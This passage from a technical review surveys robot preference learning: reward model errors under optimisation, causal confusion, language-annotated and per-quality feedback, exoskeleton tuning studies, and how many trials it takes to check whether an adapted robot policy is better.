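In the worst case, where the error falls mainly on the plans that the robot picks, choosing among the best 64 of 256 plans leads to a shortfall of 1.7σ. Choosing the single best leads to a shortfall of 16σ, although if the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 is only about three standard deviations above the average. Optimisation makes this kind of error more likely to matter, and accuracy on ordinary pairs reveals little about it. The model must still rank plans correctly among those the robot is most likely to choose.

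Their safest remedy estimates σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals and uses that estimate to limit the search. With this remedy, the robot achieved 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, so it would have done slightly better by ignoring the reward model. Labelling the planner's behaviour and retraining helped most, which fits the earlier finding that questions about current behaviour are the most useful.

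### Confusion after 2022

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks designed to induce particular mistakes in a reward model. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good attempts end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

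Chen and colleagues' method keeps a ranked list of attempts and uses information gain to choose which attempt to insert next. If the list has 15 attempts, four comparisons are enough to place another, and its position shows how it compares with all 15. In a task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. Ordinary information gain, which scores one pair at a time, was often statistically indistinguishable from standard preference learning. However, they ran each test only five times and describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The averages mainly reflected how many of the five runs had learned the wrong goal.

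Reward models for real robots show related errors. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) analysed three leading models and found that all three over-rewarded behaviour that human evaluators would have penalised, including unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. The researchers blame training data that consists mostly of successes, and report that including even a modest amount of real bad behaviour improved the models. *CriticHack* (2026) adds that tests of a visual reward model can hide its errors on the cases that optimisation makes more common.

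### Editing the scene to find the reason

The software can ask a person why she prefers something, but Peng and colleagues point out that she may not know why the robot failed. In their example, the owner of the glass mug sees the robot crash into the coffee table and can't tell whether the cause was the table, the mug's position or the glass. In a pilot study, five people tried to identify the relevant features without help, and none did better than chance.

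In the Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation method, the software identifies which feature changed the robot's behaviour, and the owner decides whether that feature should matter.

1. The owner watches the robot fail and demonstrates the task once.
2. The software makes edited versions of the scene, for instance with a ceramic mug or without the coffee table, and computes what the policy would do in each. It looks for the smallest number of changes after which every action of the policy is close to the matching action in her demonstration.
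3. She sees the failed attempt beside the imagined success with the ceramic mug. The software asks whether the mug's material matters for what she wants.
4. If she says it doesn't, the software copies her demonstration into scenes with every material it knows and trains the policy on all of them. If she says it does, it makes no copies.

The method saves effort in the last step. One test environment has 81 colours, so one demonstration and one answer about colour can produce training examples for all 81.

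In the main study, 20 people each judged 12 failures, giving 240 responses. The failures came from a navigation task, a grid with keys and doors, and a simulated tabletop arm. People identified the feature behind the failure significantly more often with the edited scene than with the failed attempt alone, and the benefit was greatest for the arm, which had the most possible features. The paper calls the groups separate but describes each person answering first without the edited scene and then with it. If each person did answer twice, some of the improvement could have come from judging the same failure a second time.

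The researchers assigned people a goal, such as "go to the blue object" or "go to any object". When the edited feature mattered to that goal, people recognised this 79 per cent of the time. The other 21 per cent would be a serious problem in a real home, because if the owner wrongly says that material doesn't matter, the software applies her mistake to every material it covers.

The method also needs a list of features that might change and an editor that can change them realistically. The study used simulated scenes, where both are easy to provide, and a program generated its demonstrations. The search tries possible edits one by one. If each of two objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours, there would be 216 ways to change one feature and 16,144 ways to change two. A cluttered kitchen has far more features, and some of them, such as where an object stands, may be missing from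 the list.

### Attaching a reason to an answer

Hwang and colleagues avoid the scene editor by attaching a sentence to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their model represents each clip as a list of numbers, and a language model represents the sentence as a direction in the same space. The software splits each clip's representation φ into a part along the reason's direction ψ and a remainder:

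$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training requires the first part to explain the preference and pushes the second part to give both clips the same score. In a simplified case with one number for size and one for redness, the large red cube might be (1, 1) and the small blue one (0, 0). If the reason points along the size axis, the difference in size must explain the choice, and training removes any credit for redness.

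When the colours were swapped, adding reasons raised the accuracy of predictions about picking up cubes from 17 to 71 per cent for a model trained on picking and pushing together. Training on four tasks raised accuracy to 96 per cent with reasons and 53 per cent without. The model improved even without reasons because the large cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, which removed part of the confusion. People wouldn't have to explain every choice. In a version that used object measurements instead of images, giving reasons for a quarter of the answers led to 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 54 per cent for a standard model without any.

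A program wrote all these reasons, and in the cube tests they were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be unreliable, and they have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

### Judging one quality at a time

Real choices often involve several reasons. One robot picks up a slice of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. Another uses a spatula but drops the toast. A person asked which attempt was better overall has to weigh hygiene against dropped toast, and her answer doesn't show how she weighed them.

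In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) have people compare two complete attempts on one quality at a time, such as speed, hygiene or how neatly the toast lies on the plate. They train one reward model that takes a video and the name of a quality, and they apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each quality separately.

The model then scores every recorded attempt on every quality, and the policy learns to reproduce each attempt from an instruction that includes its scores. To get a fast, hygienic attempt, the user asks for high scores on speed and hygiene. The robot also learns from bad attempts, because their low scores mark them as bad.

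Torne and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. They mainly compared it with people's overall preferences, which they used in two ways.

| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube in the right bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
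| Overall preference, same number of answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |

People who judge five qualities give five answers about each pair, so the new method might do better simply because it collects more answers. For toast, people compared 295 pairs and gave about 1,480 answers. The first version of overall preference uses the same number of pairs, so it tests what the extra judgements add once people have watched a given set of attempts. The second collects as many overall answers as the new method does (1,492 for toast) by having people compare about five times as many pairs. Its average success was only one point higher than the first version's, so the number of answers doesn't explain the new method's advantage. Both versions train the policy the same way as the new method, so the training doesn't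 explain it either.

The match was incomplete for shorts. Matching ten qualities for each of 239 pairs would have required about 2,400 overall answers, but the researchers collected 1,336. Collecting these still took longer than the separate judgements did.

The cube task also inflates the average gap. The user asked for one of three bowls by requesting a high score for it, but the other methods could not receive that request, and their success rates were close to the one in three expected by chance. The advantage is still large without the cube task, with averages of 73 per cent for separate qualities, 39 for overall preference with the same number of answers, and 40 for copying.

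"Freeform" applies fully only to the toast task, where people chose their own qualities and used 41 different labels. The researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance for the other three tasks. People answered about each quality roughly 1.85 times as fast as they gave an overall judgement, since they watched each pair only once. At that rate, judging five qualities would take roughly 2.7 times as long as one overall judgement.

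Naming a quality doesn't completely prevent causal confusion. If every hygienic attempt happened under a bright lamp, the model could still learn to recognise "hygiene" by the light. Torne and colleagues didn't test this. The method also leaves the trade-off between speed and hygiene to the user, who has to decide how high a score to request for each.

### Saying what should change

A person can also state a reason without comparing attempts. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the person watches one attempt and says what should be different, such as "move farther from the stove".

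The software first learns from pairs of movements, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. It adjusts its representations until the change from movement A to movement B points in the same direction as the sentence's representation. When the owner comments on a movement with representation φ, the software adds the comment's representation ψ. The sum, φ + ψ, represents an imaginary movement that follows her advice. The software then trains the reward function as if she had preferred the imaginary movement to the real one.

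She could have asked for more speed but mentioned the stove, so the software also concludes that moving away from the stove would please her more than any other change. In simulation, using both conclusions worked better than using either alone. But a person may mention whatever is easiest to notice, which would make the second conclusion wrong.

Hirota and colleagues ran three studies with ten people each, using a real robot arm that took a spoon from a hook above a stove while avoiding a pan. In the study that compared the two kinds of feedback, each person gave 20 comments and answered 20 comparisons. On average, they rated the experience of giving comments 23.9 per cent higher than that of answering comparisons. Comments also took 11.3 per cent less time, including typing, because people watched one movement instead of two. Over the whole session, they rated the movements the robot selected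 significantly better with comments than with comparisons.

Nine of the ten participants found comments time-efficient, but only one said the same about comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient and only six found comments convenient, so the quicker method still took more effort for some. The software picked the comparisons at random, and choosing them better might have narrowed the gap. When the researchers used information gain to choose which movements people commented on, ratings improved slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

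The robot chose from only 32 recorded movements, and its training sentences covered only speed, distance from the pan, and success in picking up the spoon. An owner who dislikes the noise the spoon makes against the hook could say so, but the software would have no direction for noise. Hirota and colleagues also note that people often say things like "Be careful around that stove", which doesn't specify what the robot should change.

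### What a stated reason leaves out

A robot can start this exchange itself. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real Franka arm named the feature it was uncertain about before asking for demonstrations, and Merker and colleagues did the same with comparisons. But their software works from a list of candidate features, so it can't name one that isn't on the list, and neither can the person if she hasn't noticed it.

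The feeding robot shows how easily both can miss something. Someone who watched its training attempts might say that she prefers the spoon closer to her mouth. This is true, but as long as every spoon comes from the front, it fits both the correct distance and the signed distance. She wouldn't think to add that the spoon shouldn't go behind her head, because no attempt had gone there. Checking the reward model against more of her answers may not help. Bakshi and Bose warn that their own safeguard can't detect a bias the model shares with the person who calibrates it.

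A reason can also be correct and complete for what a clip shows but miss a later consequence. Suppose the owner compares two clips and prefers the one where the robot puts a washed mug straight into the cupboard, because it is quicker than drying it first. She gives that reason, and the robot learns it correctly. A week later the cupboard smells of mould. Both clips ended when the cupboard door closed, so nothing in them would have prompted her to mention damp.

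## Checking whether the adapted robot is better

Once a robot has learned from its owner's feedback, someone has to decide whether to keep the new policy or go back to the old one. Only the owner knows what she wanted, but her judgment may be unreliable because she has watched only a few attempts and probably expects her feedback to have helped. The robot may also now behave differently in situations she hasn't seen.

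### Judging an update by watching it

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people judge such changes. The study recruited 308 people online and analysed results from 280. Each participant gave feedback to a simulated agent crossing a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every move. Participants learned these scores in advance, so the study measured how well they could apply a given standard rather than how well they knew their own preferences.

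In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent on one board and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The software then picked, from a small set of pretrained policies, the one that best matched all the corrections so far. What participants saw next depended on their group.

- The control group saw only a notice that the agent had changed, and the software adopted every update automatically.
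- The same-board group watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-board group watched both policies on a board drawn at random.
- The contrast group watched both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

Everyone outside the control group was then warned that updates could make the agent worse, and chose which policy to keep. In the control group, 74 per cent of updates improved the score on the board where the participant had given feedback, but only 65 per cent improved the average score over 18 boards. The software selected each new policy by how well it agreed with the corrections, so replaying it on the corrected board tends to make it look better than it is.

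When an update didn't improve the average score, people in the same-board group made the right choice only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 73 per cent in the contrast group. If 35 in every 100 updates fail to help, as in the control group, the same-board group would adopt about 20 of those 35 and the contrast group about 10. The two groups did about equally well on updates that did improve the average score.

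The same-board replay was better for judging that board. When an update improved the score there, 90 per cent of the same-board group's choices were correct, compared with 78 per cent of the contrast group's. People also felt that the same-board replay showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. A manufacturer that chose a display by customer ratings might therefore pick the same-board replay, which lets more bad updates through.

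At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a cash bonus. In the contrast group alone, those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves.

The contrasting display would be hard to produce in a home, because the software found the most revealing board by scoring both policies with the true reward, which nobody has for a household robot. A home version could use the learned reward instead, but it might then overlook the situations where that reward is wrong. It could also look for situations where the two policies move most differently and let the owner decide which is better, although many of those differences won't matter to her. A single extreme case can mislead her, because a policy that is slightly better almost everywhere may be much worse in the one situation she sees.

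### Comparing a preference with a measurement

Few household tasks offer an independent measurement to check the owner's opinion against, but wearable robots do. A powered exoskeleton, for example, is a motorised brace that helps the wearer's legs move. The wearer can say which setting she prefers, and a breathing mask can measure how much energy she uses.

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people tuned a hip exoskeleton while walking on a treadmill. None had used an exoskeleton before. They used a thumbstick to adjust four timings: when the motors' backward push on the thigh began and peaked, and when the forward push began and peaked. They stopped when they found a setting they liked, after an average of 10.9 minutes and a median of 30.5 settings.

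At their preferred settings, people used 16.6 per cent less energy than when they wore the exoskeleton with its motors providing no assistance. Individual savings ranged from 12 to 22 per cent. The exoskeleton's weight makes walking harder, so the researchers estimate a smaller saving of 13.1 per cent compared with not wearing it. But people felt less in control when the motors provided assistance, and their average score on a questionnaire about this fell from 0.80 to 0.49 out of 1.

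The researchers then moved one timing at a time by 4 or 8 per cent of a stride in either direction. None of the four timings had a significant effect on energy use. A study of 11 people could easily miss a small effect, so they also tested whether the saving could have changed by more than 5 percentage points. They ruled this out for 14 of the 16 variations. At about one stride per second, 8 per cent of a stride is about 80 milliseconds. The thumbstick let wearers adjust the timings in steps of about 5 milliseconds, which was more precise than they needed to save energy.

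This tolerance also makes it hard to know how much the tuning achieved. The study compared the preferred settings with no assistance, but not with the setting everyone started from. On average, people's preferred timings were within 6 percentage points of the starting ones, so the starting setting might have saved many of them nearly as much energy. But it might have saved less, because changing several timings at once could have a larger effect than changing one, and some people ended up much further from the starting timings.

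Preferred timings differed between people by as much as 22.5 per cent of a stride. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that people were also judging comfort, although the instructions asked for a preferred setting "that reduces walking effort". Or many settings may have felt the same, and people stopped at an arbitrary one. Each person tuned the exoskeleton only once, so the results can't separate these explanations.

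An earlier study of ankle exoskeletons, *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), did ask people to repeat the task. It tested 12 people who were new to exoskeletons and 12 who knew about them. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), the controls were a blank grid on a touch screen. One axis changed the strength of the push and the other its timing, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

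Choosing only by feel, people took 105 seconds on average to settle on a preference, and they returned to similar settings in later trials. For strength, the standard deviation of one person's choices averaged 1.7 newton-metres, while preferences across the group ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, so the differences between people did not come only from where each person happened to stop adjusting. For timing, the standard deviation averaged 1.5 per cent of a stride and the group's range was only about 5 per cent, so people's preferences were harder to tell apart.

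A repeatable preference can still change with experience. Newcomers wanted a stronger push as the experiment went on, and knowledgeable users wanted a stronger one than newcomers did. A setting that someone approves in her first hour may therefore seem too weak a week later. Ingraham and colleagues didn't measure how the preferred settings affected energy use.

Wearers may not notice when an exoskeleton saves them energy. Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022), in *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, asked ten people in ankle exoskeletons whether each two-minute walk took more exertion than the one before. On average, energy use had to change by 22.7 per cent before people answered correctly three quarters of the time. This threshold ranged from 6 per cent for the most sensitive person to 70 per cent for the least. On the study's average curve, people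 would correctly identify a change of 16.6 per cent about 69 per cent of the time. The researchers note that people adjust their walking to save as little as 5 per cent, so they may respond to savings they can't consciously report.

### Preferred during tuning, rejected afterwards

In the exoskeleton studies, people controlled the settings themselves and could return to one they had liked. When software chooses the settings and the person only ranks them, the result can be worse than the starting point. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (Welker, Voloshina and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case.

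A man with a below-knee amputation tried five controllers for a motorised foot, walking with each for 23 seconds at a time and saying whether it was better or worse than the previous one. The software turned his answers into scores and used them to design the next five. At the end, he compared the optimised controller with the one the search had started from and with a generic one. He ranked the starting controller first, calling it "just right", and the optimised one last, calling it "too passive".

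The cause isn't clear. Perhaps 23 seconds was too short to judge a controller, his preferences changed as he got used to the foot, or a few wrong answers sent the search in the wrong direction. With only one participant, the result could also be chance, since someone ranking three controllers at random would put the optimised one last a third of the time. This is weak evidence against learning from rankings, but it is a strong reason to include the original controller in the final test, because without it nobody would have noticed that he preferred it.

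Approval during tuning was also a poor guide in two other cases. He and another participant told the researchers what to change as they walked, and later tried the resulting controllers again without knowing which was which. One said his "didn't feel good later", and the other said his had "definitely not enough push-off". They also used more energy with these controllers than with anything else in the same test, 14 and 6 per cent more than with the generic controller. The owner of a household robot would learn more from trying the old and new policies on another day, without knowing which is running, than from giving her opinion straight after training.

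Another option is to tune the device using measurements instead of opinions. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, used a model to predict from sensor readings of ankle movement which of two settings would save more energy. They had trained the model on about 3,600 conditions tested in a laboratory. After an hour of tuning outdoors, ten people walked 9 per cent faster than in normal shoes and used 17 per cent less energy to cover the same distance.

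The researchers measured these benefits directly in a separate test, so errors in the model that guided the tuning couldn't inflate the result. The personalised setting gave roughly twice the benefit of a generic one. But this worked only because they had decided in advance that energy and speed were what mattered. If the owner of a household robot wants it to be less annoying in the mornings, no sensor can measure whether it has succeeded.

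### How many attempts a fair test needs

Some household tasks have a clear result, such as whether a mug arrives unbroken, so the owner could count each policy's successes. But a fair test would take far more attempts than most people expect.

Even 200 attempts per method can leave the answer uncertain. In the plug-insertion tests by Tang and colleagues, PreferenceFlow succeeded 181 times and copying the same takeovers succeeded 169 times. Writing p and q for the two success rates and n for the number of attempts with each method, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is approximately

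$$(q-p) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The observed lead is 6 percentage points, but its interval, −0.5 to 12.5, just includes zero. PreferenceFlow clearly outperforms the unadapted policy, which succeeded 138 times. The interval for that difference is 14 to 29 points.

To plan a test, the owner would have to decide how large an improvement she wants to detect. If she wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of attempts she needs with each policy is about

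$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{(q-p)^2}$$

| Old success rate | New success rate | Attempts needed with each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% | 80% | 290 |
| 70% | 90% | 60 |
| 84.5% | 90.5% | 470 |

The last row uses the rates for copying and PreferenceFlow, so an experiment designed to detect the difference between them would have needed more than twice as many attempts. To detect a rise from 70 to 80 per cent, the owner would need 580 attempts in total. If the robot fetches five mugs a day, the test would take almost four months, and the robot would have to use the old policy for half of it.

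A household is more likely to try each policy about ten times. The better policy would then get more successes only about 60 per cent of the time and fewer 22 per cent of the time, with ties making up the rest. Someone who chose the policy with more successes could easily reject a real improvement.

Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of attempts needed, because only the starts where one succeeds and the other fails help to tell them apart. Suppose only the new policy succeeds in 11 per cent of starts and only the old one succeeds in 1 per cent, which also gives a gain of 10 points. Trying both policies from about 90 starts would then be enough, instead of 290 attempts with each. The saving is smaller if results from the same start vary a lot, as they may with a generative policy.

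Rare accidents are even harder to rule out. If the robot carries the glass mug 20 times without dropping it, the chance of a drop could still be as high as 14 per cent. The robot would need about 300 deliveries in a row without a drop to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 1 per cent.

Each attempt needs a second score for whether the robot did the task the way its owner wanted, as in the benchmark of household preferences.

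### Trying the change on a simulated copy

A robot could make hundreds of attempts in simulation without breaking anything. Simulation matters most when the robot touches people, because every physical trial of a bad policy could hurt someone.

*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents this kind of check for a robot arm that washes a person in bed. The robot may also lean on the person's stomach and shoulder while it wipes their upper arm. Its controller ranks goals such as following the wiping path and keeping the force on each body part below a comfort limit. It gives the first goal priority, then uses any remaining freedom of movement for the next. Giving the stomach's force limit a higher rank can therefore increase the force on the shoulder, so the robot tries new rankings in a simulation of itself and the person.

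1. The person says something like "my stomach hurts a bit". The software lowers the force limit for the stomach and records the position of the arm and body.
2. The arm moves away to a safe position.
3. The software sets up the same situation in the simulation.
4. It tries different rankings there until the learning settles.
5. The real arm returns and continues with the new ranking.

The learning took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved. The person has to wait while the robot learns, but doesn't have to experience the rankings that failed.

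Eight people without visible mobility limitations tested the system on a real robot arm that wiped ground coffee off their limbs. Seven preferred the new method to a simpler one that changed the ranking whenever a force exceeded its limit. If all eight had chosen at random, at least seven would still have picked the same method about 7 per cent of the time. The new method scored 3.06 out of 5 for task performance, and the simpler one scored 2.53. Their ratings were closer for safety (4.65 and 4.59) and comfort (4.82 and 4.65). The evidence that the new method felt safer is therefore weaker than the evidence that it cleaned better.

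The simulated copy doesn't have to match the person's shape exactly. When Madan and colleagues made its collision shapes less accurate, the robot needed only 12 per cent more feedback. This result doesn't cover errors about comfort. The initial force limits come from published pain thresholds and a survey in which 98 people marked where they would accept a robot's touch, having seen only a sketch of the robot. The researchers warn that people's stated preferences can differ from how real contact feels, which depends on its speed and duration as well as its force. They add that comfort also changes with posture, clothing and tiredness.

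The simulation can show that a ranking keeps the force on the stomach below the limit, but not that the limit is right. If the person has a new bruise under a sleeve, the camera that helps build the simulated copy won't detect it, and a ranking that makes the robot press on the bruise could pass. The first contact after an update is therefore still a test of that update, and the robot needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the simulation. This arm has a fast low-level controller that yields to sudden movements such as muscle spasms.

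A simulated kitchen would have similar gaps. The robot could make 290 deliveries with each policy overnight, but if the simulated mug were less slippery than the real one, the estimated drop rate would be too low however many deliveries it made. A robot that puts wet mugs straight into the cupboard would also pass, unless the simulation included damp and ran long enough for mould to grow.
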